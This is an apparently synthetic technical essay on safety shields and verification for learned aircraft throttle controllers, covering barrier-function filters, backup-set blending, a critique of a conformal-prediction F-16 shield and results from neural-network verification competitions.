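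Memory makes the game grow quickly. In the worst case the work scales with the number of states to the power k + 1, times the number of actions. With 100 speeds and 10 throttle settings, that is 100,000 operations for an acceleration limit and 10 million for a jerk limit. Cano and colleagues reduce it by solving the lower-order limits first and discarding any sequence that already violates them. In one test, a simulated car on a grid of about 65,000 positions, this took 24 seconds where solving everything at once ran past the 60-second timeout. When they allowed the car more speed and loosened the limits, the early rounds discarded nothing and every method timed out. (The computation happens before operation, so a timeout restricts what designers can build and doesn't slow the shield down in use.)

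### Barrier functions

Both a Simplex switch and the two-position game move the throttle from one extreme to the other. A control barrier function filter corrects it by degrees. According to Hobbs and colleagues, barrier functions began as a tool for verifying systems on paper, and researchers later turned them into filters that run during operation. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter then requires

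dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set α(h) is large and h may fall quickly. Closer to the edge h must fall more slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. At each cycle the filter picks the command closest to the network's that satisfies this inequality, which is a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program.

Leave out the engine lag for a moment, so that a throttle position u between 0 and 1 gives an acceleration of 7u − 3 at once. Take h = V − 420 and α(h) = 0.5h. The inequality becomes

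7u ≥ 3 − 0.5 (V − 420)

At 430 ft/s the filter allows any throttle position. It starts to override an idle command at 426 ft/s and requires 14 percent throttle at 424 ft/s and 43 percent at the speed floor, which is just enough to hold a steady speed.

With the lag restored, this filter stops working. The rate of change of V − 420 is the acceleration the engine is producing now, and the throttle can't alter that immediately. The inequality contains no u, so it is true or false whatever the filter chooses. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a relative degree above one and point to higher-order barrier functions as the remedy. These apply the condition twice. First define

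ψ = a + α₁ (V − 420)

which stays positive as long as the aircraft isn't losing speed too fast for its height above the floor. Then require dψ/dt + α₂ψ ≥ 0. Since the lag makes the acceleration change at a rate of (7u − 3 − a)/2, this works out as

(7u − 3 − a)/2 + α₁a + α₂ψ ≥ 0

and the throttle is back in the inequality. The theorem requires the speed to start at or above the floor with ψ at zero or more, and some available throttle position to satisfy the inequality at all times. The speed then never drops below the floor.

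The constants determine whether a suitable throttle position always exists. With α₁ = α₂ = 1, an aircraft at idle must be at least 3 ft/s above the floor for ψ to be positive, twice the margin the engine needs. Raising α₁ to 2 would cut this to 1.5 ft/s, but satisfying the inequality at that point would take 171 percent throttle. The largest α₁ for which full throttle can always satisfy the inequality is 7/6, which leaves a margin of 2.6 ft/s, about 1 ft/s more than necessary. Raising α₂ makes the filter act later and more abruptly. At idle, it begins to add throttle 6 ft/s above the floor with α₂ = 1, and 3.3 ft/s above with α₂ = 10.

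A loss of thrust can invalidate the proof before it endangers the aircraft. If full throttle adds only 2 ft/s each second, an aircraft at idle, flying 3 ft/s above the speed floor, would need 120 percent throttle to satisfy the inequality with α₁ = 1. The optimisation therefore has no solution, even though full throttle would still keep the aircraft's speed at least 0.7 ft/s above the floor. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases.

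An airspeed sensor that reads too high can keep the aircraft below the speed floor indefinitely. When a network holds its command at idle, the filter reduces the deceleration as the aircraft nears the floor, and the aircraft settles there at 43 percent throttle. If the sensor reads 2 ft/s too high, the aircraft instead settles at 418 ft/s, which is 2 ft/s below the floor, even though the optimisation has a valid solution at every cycle.

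Designers could recover the missing margin by building h from the exact safe set, subtracting the recovery loss from V − 420. That h depends on engine power, so the ordinary inequality works again. But designers must first calculate the exact safe set, which Hobbs and colleagues identify as the main difficulty of the method. A realistic aircraft model has many more variables than the two in the speed example.

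### Backup sets and blending

The backup-set method requires only a small safe set, called the backup set, and a backup controller that keeps the aircraft inside it. Designers don't have to calculate a large safe set in advance. In the speed example, the backup set contains every state in which the aircraft is at or above the speed floor and not losing speed, and the backup controller keeps the aircraft there by applying full throttle.

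During flight, the shield simulates the backup from the current state x over the next T seconds. Let φ(θ, x) be the predicted state after θ seconds of backup control. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, define the margin as

h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), the smallest h(φ(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T }

where h measures the margin to the requirement and h_b the margin inside the backup set. The states with h_I ≥ 0 form the implicit safe set, "implicit" because the shield tests one state at a time and never draws the boundary. At idle and 430 ft/s, the predicted recovery bottoms out at 428.5, so h_I is 8.5. (This assumes that h_b, which combines a speed with an acceleration, has a scale on which it isn't the smaller number.)

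Under the theorem, a backup controller that keeps the aircraft in the backup set also keeps it in the much larger implicit safe set. The simulation covers only T seconds, but the guarantee has no time limit, because each recovery ends in the backup set, where the aircraft can stay. A half-second simulation of full throttle from idle shows a speed loss of only 1.1 ft/s. Without the requirement to end in the backup set, a shield relying on that simulation would accept states from which the speed later falls 0.4 ft/s below the floor.

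A barrier filter can use h_I too, but it must then calculate how each point on the predicted recovery would shift with a small change in the current state. For a model with eight state variables, that means solving 64 extra equations alongside the simulation. Singletary's team avoids this by mixing the desired command k_d with the backup command k_b:

k = (1 − λ) k_d + λ k_b,  with λ = e^(−β max(0, h_I))

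The backup has full control at the edge of the implicit safe set, where λ is 1, and λ shrinks towards zero further inside. A second theorem guarantees that the blended command keeps the aircraft in the set, provided the desired controller's output doesn't jump as the state changes. The margin h doesn't have to be smooth, so designers can enforce both a minimum and a maximum speed by taking the smaller of the two margins.

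If the network commands idle and the backup commands full throttle, the blended throttle position equals λ. With β = 0.5, it is 8 percent at h_I = 5, 37 percent at h_I = 2 and 100 percent at zero. The aircraft settles where λ reaches the 43 percent needed for steady flight, which is 1.7 ft/s above the floor. With β = 0.1, it settles 8.5 ft/s above. The smaller β takes more control away from the network but damps the approach better. Singletary and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested the method on a modified F-16. The aircraft bobbed gently as the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and they accepted this to leave the pilot more authority.

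Settling above the floor gives some protection against errors that the theorem doesn't cover. With β = 0.5, an airspeed reading 2 ft/s too high leaves the aircraft at 419.7 ft/s, compared with 418 ft/s under the barrier filter. An incorrect model is harder to allow for. In the F-16 model, the load factor followed its command with a simple lag, like the engine in the speed example, so it never overshot. The real load factor overshot its limits by fractions of a g. Such errors compound over longer predictions, so Hobbs and colleagues describe a trade-off in which designers do more work in advance to find a larger backup set, which shortens the recovery that the shield has to simulate.

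### How much each design restricts the controller

No shield that protects the floor can let the engine stay at idle less than 1.5 ft/s above it. With the settings used so far, all four designs intervene earlier:

| Design | Height above the floor at which it overrides idle | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex, 10 checks a second | 1.8 ft/s | Full throttle at once |
| Game, one decision every 2 s | 8 ft/s | Full throttle at once |
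| Higher-order barrier, α₁ = α₂ = 1 | 6 ft/s | Gradual |
| Backup set with blending, β = 0.5 | 6.1 ft/s (10 percent throttle) | Gradual |

The settings account for much of the difference. A game with 0.1-second turns and a fine grid would come close to the Simplex figure, and a larger α₂ lowers the barrier filter's figure from 6 to 3.3. Hobbs and colleagues compared Simplex switches with barrier filters on a simulated vehicle accelerating towards a wall, using both precomputed and simulated safe sets. All four combinations let the vehicle use nearly the same range of positions and speeds, though the barrier filters were slightly more conservative because of α.

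*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measures how restrictive a shield is by the set of states in which it leaves the command unchanged. The blending formula does badly by this measure because λ never quite reaches zero, so the backup always has at least a slight influence. The paper's main criticism applies to backup-based designs in general. These shields check whether the backup could recover from the current state, but the network may be about to recover by itself.

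The criticism matters most when the backup is weak. Suppose the backup opens the throttle to only 60 percent, which makes recovery from idle cost 3 ft/s, and a gust leaves the aircraft at idle at 422. The network responds correctly with full throttle, which would bring the speed no lower than 420.5. A method called model predictive shielding tests the network's command for one control cycle followed by the backup. That test fails, since the backup can't recover from there, so the shield replaces full throttle with 60 percent and the speed falls to 419. (The gust had already put the aircraft outside the set that the shield's theorem covers.)

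A newer method, gatekeeper, also tries later switching times and keeps the latest safe one. In this case it finds that running the network for 1.2 seconds and then switching to the backup is safe, so it leaves the network in control. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the network's command unchanged wherever model predictive shielding does, and sometimes where model predictive shielding would override it. However, gatekeeper has to predict the network's commands as well as the aircraft's motion. Until its next check, its guarantee depends on the network behaving as predicted, which a policy still learning in flight might not do.

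## A learned F-16 throttle under a conformal shield

The shields described so far predict the aircraft's motion from equations their designers trust. Beirami and Islam instead fitted a simple predictor to recorded flights and used conformal prediction, a statistical method, to set a margin for its errors. In their hardest scenario, a learned F-16 throttle met its requirement in 95 percent of runs with this shield and in 60 percent without it. Some improvement is probably real, but the probabilistic guarantee they claim doesn't follow from their method.

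### The simulated aircraft

Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues (2018) released AeroBench in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* to give verification researchers a realistic aircraft model, because earlier proofs about aircraft motion had often relied on very simple ones, such as a point mass. The full model has 16 variables. Twelve describe the aircraft's velocity, orientation, rotation and position, one describes the engine's lag, and three belong to the inner control loop. The aerodynamic forces come from wind-tunnel tables, and the engine behaves differently above 70 percent throttle, where the afterburner comes on.

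The benchmark contains an easy, a medium and a hard problem. The hard one uses all 16 variables, and the question is whether an automatic recovery will always keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. Engine control is the easy one. Only airspeed and engine power vary, and the airspeed must get within 5 percent of the setpoint in 60 seconds. AeroBench's own controller for this problem is proportional, meaning that it sets the throttle according to the size of the speed error. It passes in the sample run that Heidlauf and colleagues show, an acceleration from 1,000 to about 2,200 ft/s.

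Beirami and Islam used this two-variable version for their 60-second flights. Most of AeroBench's detail is in the parts they left out, although they call it a high-fidelity simulator. With pitch, altitude and angle of attack frozen at trim, the aircraft can't climb, sink or stall however slowly it flies, and the inner loop has nothing to control. AeroBench also lacks sensor and actuator models, so they had to add the noise, delay and throttle limits in their harder tests themselves. A re-implementation of the model, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *f16_flight_dynamics*, carries a notice that it is meant for testing autopilots and analysis methods, with no claim of accuracy.

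### One policy flown in three ways

The reward for each step, described in words earlier, is

r_t = −|V_t − V*| / V* − α (u_t − u_(t−1))² + β · 1[ |V_t − V*| / V* ≤ 0.05 ]

where V* is the setpoint, u the throttle position, and the last bracket equals 1 when the error is within 5 percent and 0 otherwise. Beirami and Islam don't give the values of α and β. Although the reward leaves out the STL formula, its bonus covers the same condition that the formula checks in the nominal case, an error of at most 5 percent. The harder scenarios demand 4, 3 and finally 2 percent. The bonus doesn't grow as the error shrinks below 5 percent, so only the error term pushed the policy that close.

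They flew the trained policy in three modes:

- **Bare policy.** The network's throttle command goes straight to the engine.
- **Rate limiter.** The throttle may change by at most s per step. Beirami and Islam call this the "STL shield", although it never evaluates an STL formula or predicts anything.
- **Conformal shield.** A predictor forecasts the airspeed for different throttle positions, and the shield chooses among them according to the formula's worst-case robustness. The same kind of rate limit applies.

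The conformal shield contains a rate limit, so any gain over the bare policy may come partly from smoother throttle movements. To find out what forecasting adds, we have to compare the shield with the rate limiter alone.

### How conformal prediction sets a margin

The predictor is a linear formula for the airspeed one step ahead:

V̂_(t+1) = a V_t + b P_t + c u_t + d

Here P is engine power, and a, b, c and d are constants fitted to flights of the bare policy in nominal conditions. A fitted formula makes errors, and split conformal prediction measures them on data that played no part in the fitting. The residual for each of these calibration steps is the absolute difference between the actual and predicted speed. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, give the rule for turning n residuals into a margin. Sort them from smallest to largest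 and take the one in position

⌈ (n + 1)(1 − δ) ⌉

where δ is the accepted probability of a miss and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this residual q̂. The prediction interval for a new step is V̂ ± q̂.

Suppose there are nine residuals: 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.19 and 0.40 ft/s. Beirami and Islam set δ at 0.30, so the position is 10 × 0.7 = 7 and q̂ is the seventh-smallest residual, 0.13 ft/s. A tenth residual is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has a 70 percent chance of falling among the lowest seven, and therefore inside the interval.

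The argument works for any predictor and any distribution of errors, though a poor predictor gets a wide interval. It does require the ten residuals to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. If the new step comes from a different kind of flight, its residual may tend to be larger than the others, and the 70 percent guarantee no longer holds.

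Even when the assumption is true, conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all situations. Lindemann and colleagues point out that this "marginal" coverage does not guarantee coverage under each specific condition. Suppose nine steps in ten are steady flight and one in ten comes just after a setpoint change, when a shield matters most. Intervals that are correct in 78 percent of the steady steps and in none of the steps after a setpoint change still achieve 70 percent coverage overall.

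### One decision of the shield

Ten times a second, the shield evaluates the throttle positions within s of the last one. For each position, it forecasts the airspeed over six steps, or 0.6 seconds, by applying the predictor repeatedly. It then widens the forecast by the conformal margin and computes the formula's robustness at the worst speed in that range. If any positions have positive worst-case robustness, the shield applies the "most permissive" of them. Otherwise, it applies the position with the largest worst-case robustness.

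Beirami and Islam don't define "most permissive". The phrase most naturally means the throttle position closest to the network's command, but their equation always selects the position with the largest worst-case robustness and doesn't include the network's command. A shield programmed from the equation would set the throttle regardless of the network's output, so its score wouldn't measure the learned policy.

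This example shows one decision on the natural reading. It uses the simple aircraft of the previous section, which loses 3 ft/s each second at idle, gains 4 ft/s each second at full thrust and has an engine lag of 2 seconds. The values of s (0.05) and q̂ (0.01 ft/s) are illustrative. The flight is in its final seconds under the 2 percent requirement, so the speed must stay above 490 ft/s. The speed is now 490.65 ft/s. Engine power and the last throttle position are both at 30 percent, so the aircraft is losing 0.9 ft/s each second.

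1. The network commands a throttle of 0.28.
2. The shield forecasts a speed of 490.10 ft/s after six steps at that setting.
3. It subtracts 0.01 for each step, 0.06 in total, which leaves 490.04.
4. The worst-case robustness is 0.04/500 = 0.00008. This is positive, so the shield passes the command.

A tenth of a second later, the speed is 490.56 ft/s and the rate limit allows a throttle of at most 0.33. The worst-case forecast for 0.33 is 489.97, so no allowed position qualifies, and the shield applies 0.33 as the best available. It keeps opening the throttle as fast as the limit allows, but the speed falls to a minimum of 489.9 about a second later, and the flight fails. Opening the throttle at the same rate from the first decision would have kept the speed at 490.05 or above. Both forecasts were accurate, but they ended before the engine had fully responded to the throttle. The backup-set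 method avoids this mistake by requiring every forecast to end in a state the aircraft can hold.

Another gap in the printed predictor is that it forecasts airspeed but not engine power, which it needs as an input for the next step. Beirami and Islam mention forecasts of engine power in their introduction, but neither of their algorithms contains one. The omission could matter a great deal, because the throttle affects speed mainly through engine power. In the example aircraft, going from idle to full throttle changes the speed by 0.57 ft/s over six steps. A forecast that holds engine power constant predicts a change of only 0.10 ft/s, so the shield would underestimate the effect of its own commands more than fivefold.

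### Results

In nominal conditions, Beirami and Islam lowered the airspeed setpoint from 500 to 450 ft/s. The bare policy settled in 2.3 seconds and overshot by about 5.9 percent. The rate limiter took 4.7 seconds to settle, and the conformal shield took 6.3, nearly three times as long as the bare policy. Beirami and Islam attribute the conformal shield's slower settling to its more conservative margin. All three ended with an error of about 1.45 ft/s.

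The times are surprisingly short for an aircraft. To get from 500 ft/s to within 5 percent of 450, the aircraft must lose at least 27.5 ft/s, and doing that in 2.3 seconds takes an average deceleration of 12 ft/s². In level flight, drag would have to exceed thrust by 37 percent of the aircraft's weight. The FAA's figure for jets at idle is about a mile to lose 10 knots, or roughly 1.5 ft/s² at this speed. A fighter may well slow down faster than an airliner, but an eightfold difference suggests that the reduced model has too much drag or that "settling" has an unusual definition here. The times are more useful for comparing the three modes than for predicting what a real F-16 would do.

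The main experiment had four scenarios, with 20 runs for each mode in each scenario. The last three columns show how many of the 20 runs satisfied the formula:

| Scenario | Disturbances | Band and final window | Bare policy | Rate limiter | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | None | 5%, 10 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mild | Small rate limit, low noise | 4%, 8 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate | Throttle saturation, more delay or noise | 3%, 6 s | 18 | 19 | 20 |
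| Strong | Different aerodynamic model, throttle cap, stronger noise and delay, setpoint jump | 2%, 5 s | 12 | 15 | 19 |

The different aerodynamic model is a milder test than it sounds, because it still represents the same aircraft. AeroBench offers two models of the F-16's aerodynamics. One interpolates the wind-tunnel tables, and the other, the Morelli model used in the strong scenario, is a polynomial fitted to the same tables. Heidlauf and colleagues included tougher variations in their ground-collision problem, where the force and moment coefficients may be off by 40 percent and the centre of gravity by up to 25 percent.

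### What 20 runs can establish

A success rate from 20 runs is a rough estimate. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with the count at 95 percent confidence:

| Mode, strong scenario | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare policy | 12 of 20 | 60% | 36–81% |
| Rate limiter | 15 of 20 | 75% | 51–91% |
| Conformal shield | 19 of 20 | 95% | 75–99.9% |

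The conformal shield failed once and the bare policy failed eight times. If the two controllers were equally good, chance alone would split the failures at least this unevenly 2 percent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. This is reasonable evidence that the shield helps, though it narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold after correction for three comparisons. Results from the moderate scenario also suggest that the shield helps.

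The conformal shield failed once and the rate limiter five times, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 18 percent of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that forecasting adds anything to a plain limit on throttle movement. Even if both modes flew the same 20 sets of disturbances, and the conformal shield failed only where the rate limiter also failed, the probability from a paired test would still be 12.5 percent. If the true success rates are 75 and 95 percent, it would take about 60 runs per mode to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Thousands of runs would be practical, because simulation takes little computing time and Beirami and Islam report that conformal monitoring added less than two seconds.

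One of the printed figures for the rate limiter in the strong scenario also can't be right. Beirami and Islam report 15 successes in 20 flights and a mean robustness of 0.017, the same mean as for the conformal shield. With a 2 percent band, a flight's robustness can't exceed 0.020, the value for a flight with no error. Fifteen successes then add up to at most 0.300, and the five failures can only reduce the total, so the mean is at most 0.015. Even allowing for rounding, a mean of 0.017 requires at least 17 successes. Beirami and Islam explain that controllers with similar means can have very different success rates, which is true in general but can't account for this mismatch. If the rate limiter had 17 successes, Fisher's test against the conformal shield would give 61 percent instead of 18. The error may equally be in the mean, in which case the comparison stands.

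The experiment also omits two useful comparisons. Running the conformal shield with q̂ set to zero would show whether the statistical margin contributes anything beyond the forecast. Running AeroBench's proportional controller through the same four scenarios would show whether the task needs a learned policy.

### Six steps ahead in a sixty-second flight

Beirami and Islam conclude that conformal monitoring provides "a strong probabilistic safety guarantee under distribution shift", but the method does not guarantee even 70 percent, the most possible with δ at 0.30. A 70 percent guarantee would still be below the rate limiter's observed 75 percent in the strong scenario, and it would apply to tracking, not to a minimum speed.

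The interval covers one step with a probability of 70 percent, but the shield relies on six in a row. If the six errors were independent, all six intervals would be right 12 percent of the time (0.7⁶). The errors are probably related, and without knowing how, the only safe calculation is to add up the chances of a miss. Six times 30 percent is 180 percent, so the guaranteed probability that the whole forecast holds is zero. To guarantee 70 percent for all six steps this way, each interval may miss at most 5 percent of the time, which requires a wider margin.

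*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) describes a less wasteful method. It divides the error at each future step by a typical scale for that step, taken from separate data, and keeps only the largest ratio from each flight. Conformal prediction on these ratios gives one number that bounds all six errors at once with 70 percent probability.

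A longer-lasting problem is that the forecast ends before the period the formula covers for most of the flight. In nominal conditions the formula covers seconds 50 to 60, and a 0.6-second forecast first reaches that window at second 49.4, 82 percent of the way through the flight. In the strong scenario the window is 5 seconds long, and the forecast first reaches it 91 percent of the way through. Until then, the formula gives the shield no basis for choosing one throttle position over another.

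The shield may instead apply the speed band to every 0.6-second forecast from the start of the flight. The settling times hint at this, since a shield that only limited the throttle rate until the final seconds should have settled as fast as the rate limiter, assuming both used the same s. But a band that applies throughout differs from the printed requirement, and staying within it for the next 0.6 seconds still doesn't ensure that the aircraft can stay within it later.

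Lindemann and colleagues' method suits a formula about a whole flight. Each calibration flight gives one score, the robustness predicted partway through minus the robustness the flight achieved. With 200 flights and δ at 0.30, the margin C is the 141st smallest score. If C is 0.012 and the predicted robustness of a new flight is 0.030, then its actual robustness will be at least 0.018 with a probability of 70 percent. For 95 percent, C is the 191st smallest score. The method needs a predictor that can forecast the rest of the flight, and Lindemann and colleagues use recurrent neural networks. The method is only a monitor, so it estimates whether the flight will satisfy the formula but does not adjust the throttle.

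### Calibration flights and shielded flights

The coverage argument requires a new residual to come from the same source as the calibration residuals. But Beirami and Islam's calibration steps differ from the steps in a shielded flight in several ways, and these differences need different fixes.

Successive steps of one flight resemble each other: if the predictor underestimates the speed now, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. The order of the residuals therefore matters, and they are not exchangeable. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) raises the same objection to ordinary conformal prediction in a shield and instead uses adaptive conformal prediction, which keeps adjusting the margin during operation. Adaptive methods typically control the average miss rate over a long period, so misses can still cluster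 at a critical moment. Beirami and Islam describe their method as online conformal prediction, but their algorithm computes q̂ once, before the flight, and stores it. Another remedy is to take one score per flight, because separate flights can be independent even when the steps within them are not.

The conditions also differ, since the calibration flights were undisturbed and every flight in the strong scenario had noise, delay and a setpoint jump. Zhao and colleagues extend the guarantee to changed conditions by taking a higher quantile of the calibration scores. The increase depends on ε, a limit on how far the new distribution differs from the calibration distribution. One measure they use is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. With this measure and plenty of calibration data, the quantile rises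 from 1 − δ to 1 − δ + ε. At δ = 0.30 and ε = 0.10, the margin is the 80th percentile of the residuals instead of the 70th. Once ε reaches δ, no finite margin is large enough to keep the guarantee.

They illustrated this on F-16 data with a formula that requires the altitude to stay at or above 60 feet. They added random noise to one simulated flight to create 2,000 calibration flights, and slightly stronger noise to create the test flights. The ordinary margin fell short of the 80 percent coverage target, while the enlarged margin, calculated with ε = 0.142, reached it. The example is deliberately simple, and its shift is mild compared with the one in Beirami and Islam's strong scenario, where every test flight has a setpoint jump in the middle. If "nominal" excludes such jumps, no calibration flight has one. The jump then has probability one under the test distribution and zero under the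 calibration distribution, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the largest possible value.

The margin depends on the distance between the two sets of residuals, which could be smaller but has to be measured. Zhao and colleagues estimated such a distance for a simulated robot arm from 800 runs under each set of conditions. Engineers with 800 flights from the strong scenario could calibrate on those flights directly. Enlarging the margin is more useful when they have only limited data from the new conditions but can justify a limit on the shift. Beirami and Islam's calibration algorithm lists the enlargement as optional, and they report no value of ε.

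The shield also changes the flights, because it alters the throttle and takes the aircraft to speeds and power settings that are rare under the bare policy used for calibration. It chooses a throttle position by comparing forecasts, so it may favour positions where the predictor is too optimistic. Calibrating with the shield on only partly solves this, because the new residuals produce a new q̂, which changes the shield's actions and so the flights again.

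Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with a similar circle in traffic. A car plans its path using a margin for how far a pedestrian may stray from the predicted route, but the pedestrian reacts to how the car drives. Their method starts with a margin wide enough to be safe and then repeats these steps:

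1. Run the current policy many times and record what happens.
2. Recalibrate the margin on these runs.
3. Calculate how much the planned change of policy could alter the outcome, and add that amount to the margin.
4. Update the policy.

The guarantee then carries over from one policy to the next, provided there are known limits on how strongly each part of the system responds to the others. Engineers could probably calculate these limits for a two-variable aircraft model. The method also accounts for the possibility of an unlucky calibration set. With 100 calibration runs, the ordinary rule for 70 percent coverage takes the 71st smallest score, which guarantees that coverage only on average across possible calibration sets. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' rule takes the 83rd smallest, which gives 95 percent confidence that the particular set in hand provides 70 percent coverage.

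Nobody appears to have published a reply to Beirami and Islam or repeated their experiment. Their paper lists a public code repository, so other researchers could check which rule the shield follows, how it forecasts engine power and where the impossible mean comes from. Recording how often the shield overrides the network would also help, because a shield that is nearly always in control makes the learned policy irrelevant. More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't prove that the controller always works. Heidlauf and colleagues warn that even for the two-variable engine problem, simulating from a sample of starting points probably can't rule out violations, because the model is nonlinear.

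## Checking the network before flight by exhaustive computation

Simulation tests one flight at a time, whereas verification tools calculate limits on a network's outputs across a whole range of inputs. They can check the network alone or together with a model of the aircraft, which is much harder.

### The network alone

Take a throttle law with a single neuron:

z = 0.4 + 0.05 (500 − V),  u = max(0, z)

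A one-neuron network might set the throttle position to u = max(0, z), where z = 0.05(508 − V) and V is the airspeed in ft/s. The function max(0, z), known as a ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks. As the airspeed rises from 495 to 510 ft/s, z falls linearly from 0.65 to −0.1, so the throttle must lie between 0 and 0.65. Evaluating the network at the two endpoints is therefore enough to bound the throttle for every airspeed in the range. In a larger network, the tool computes an interval like this for each neuron in the first layer, uses those intervals to compute the second layer's, and continues to the output.

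A solver instead searches for a counterexample, such as an airspeed in the range that gives a throttle above 0.7. A ReLU is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its input z, and in each case the problem is linear and easy to solve. In this example, neither case gives a throttle above 0.65, so no counterexample exists. But every neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so a network with 100 such neurons has about 10³⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (2017) made the search practical for small networks by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary.

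Current tools combine the two approaches, calculating bounds first and splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose to decide. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked 13 tools and placed α,β-CROWN, which works this way, first. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one.

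They also had to tighten their rules on rounding. Many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer running the network rounds at every step, so an output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it. An error of 0.0001 hardly matters in a throttle position, but it could change which command a network selects if it picks the highest-scoring of several.

### The network and the aircraft together

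Limits on the throttle alone don't show how the airspeed will change, so the tool has to feed the throttle range into an aircraft model, calculate the range of speeds one step later, feed that range back into the network, and repeat. The result is a reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could be in.

Use the simple aircraft from earlier without its engine lag, so that its acceleration is 7u − 3, and let the neuron set the throttle once a second. With u between 0 and 0.65, the acceleration is between −3 and 1.55 ft/s². Adding this to the starting range gives speeds from 492 to 511.55 ft/s after one second. The range has widened, although this throttle law actually brings the speeds closer together:

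| Time | Speeds the aircraft can really have (ft/s) | Speeds from interval arithmetic (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 495 to 510 | 495 to 510 |
| 1 s | 496.6 to 507.0 | 492 to 511.6 |
| 2 s | 497.6 to 504.4 | 489 to 514.2 |
| 3 s | 498.2 to 502.6 | 486 to 517.8 |

The figure of 492 combines the lowest speed with a closed throttle, but the control law closes the throttle only above 508 ft/s. Interval arithmetic doesn't track which throttle setting goes with which speed, and each step starts from the previous step's inflated range. After five seconds the upper limit passes 525 ft/s, even with the throttle capped at 1, so the calculation can't prove that a good controller stays within 5 percent of 500 ft/s.

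One remedy is to keep track of how the throttle depends on the speed V. For z between −0.1 and 0.65, the throttle is at least z and at most 0.87(z + 0.1). Both limits are straight lines in V, and substituting them into the speed equation gives the exact range after one second, 496.6 to 507.0 ft/s. With many neurons, the limits give a range wider than the true one, and the excess accumulates over the steps.

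Splitting the starting range also helps. Three intervals of 5 ft/s each, checked separately, together give a range of 494.8 to 508.1 ft/s after one second, a third narrower than the result from the unsplit interval. But three pieces per variable means nine pieces for two variables and 43 million for the 16 variables of the full AeroBench model. The error also grows with the number of variables. If the range for each variable is 10 percent too wide, a box in two dimensions is 21 percent too large, and one in 16 dimensions is 4.6 times the correct size. Much of the extra volume consists of combinations of values that never occur.

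### Aircraft problems in the 2026 ARCH competition

The ARCH workshop runs a yearly friendly competition for tools that check this kind of closed loop. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results of four tools on 12 problems, all run on the same hardware. The table shows three of the tools on the aerospace problems, along with a car's cruise control, which is the closest relative of a throttle controller:

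| Problem | Physical variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | Proved, 5.2 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | Undecided |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violated, 6.8 s | Violated, 6.1 s | Violated, 1.9 s |
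| VerticalCAS, middle response | 3 | 10 s | 2 proved, 2 violated | 2 proved, 2 violated | 2 proved, 2 violated |
| VerticalCAS, worst response | 3 | 10 s | 1 proved, 3 violated | 1 proved, 3 violated | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

(Each VerticalCAS check took less than half a second. The fourth tool, immrax, also proved the cruise control, but its entry for attitude control is a proof in the text and a violation in the results table.)

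In the cruise-control problem, the car ahead brakes, and the network has to keep its own car at a safe distance. Its car's acceleration follows the network's command with a half-second lag, much as an aircraft's thrust follows the throttle. The proof covers 50 decisions, one every tenth of a second.

Each proof covers only a set of starting states, and some of these sets are tiny. In attitude control, which *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) treats as a simplified aircraft, each variable starts within a range 0.01 wide. CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 pieces to cover them. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only when the starting range of each of six variables was cut to a hundredth of its width, leaving a trillionth of the original volume.

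Proving a violation takes less computation than proving safety, because one flight that breaks the limits is enough. The airplane breaks its limits within 0.7 seconds when every uncertain variable starts at its highest value. However, the model barely resembles a real aircraft, because its mass, moments of inertia and gravity are all set to 1 and it has no separate aerodynamics.

VerticalCAS is a set of networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other one, descends towards it at one of four speeds, and has to stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. The two fastest descents, at 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s, produced violations under both pilot responses, but no advice could have prevented these violations, so they are not evidence against the networks. Even if the pilot immediately starts the strongest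 recovery in the model, a third of g, an aircraft descending at 28.5 ft/s from 133 feet is 97.5 feet away after two seconds. At 25.5 ft/s, the aircraft also comes within 100 feet if it starts from the lowest heights.

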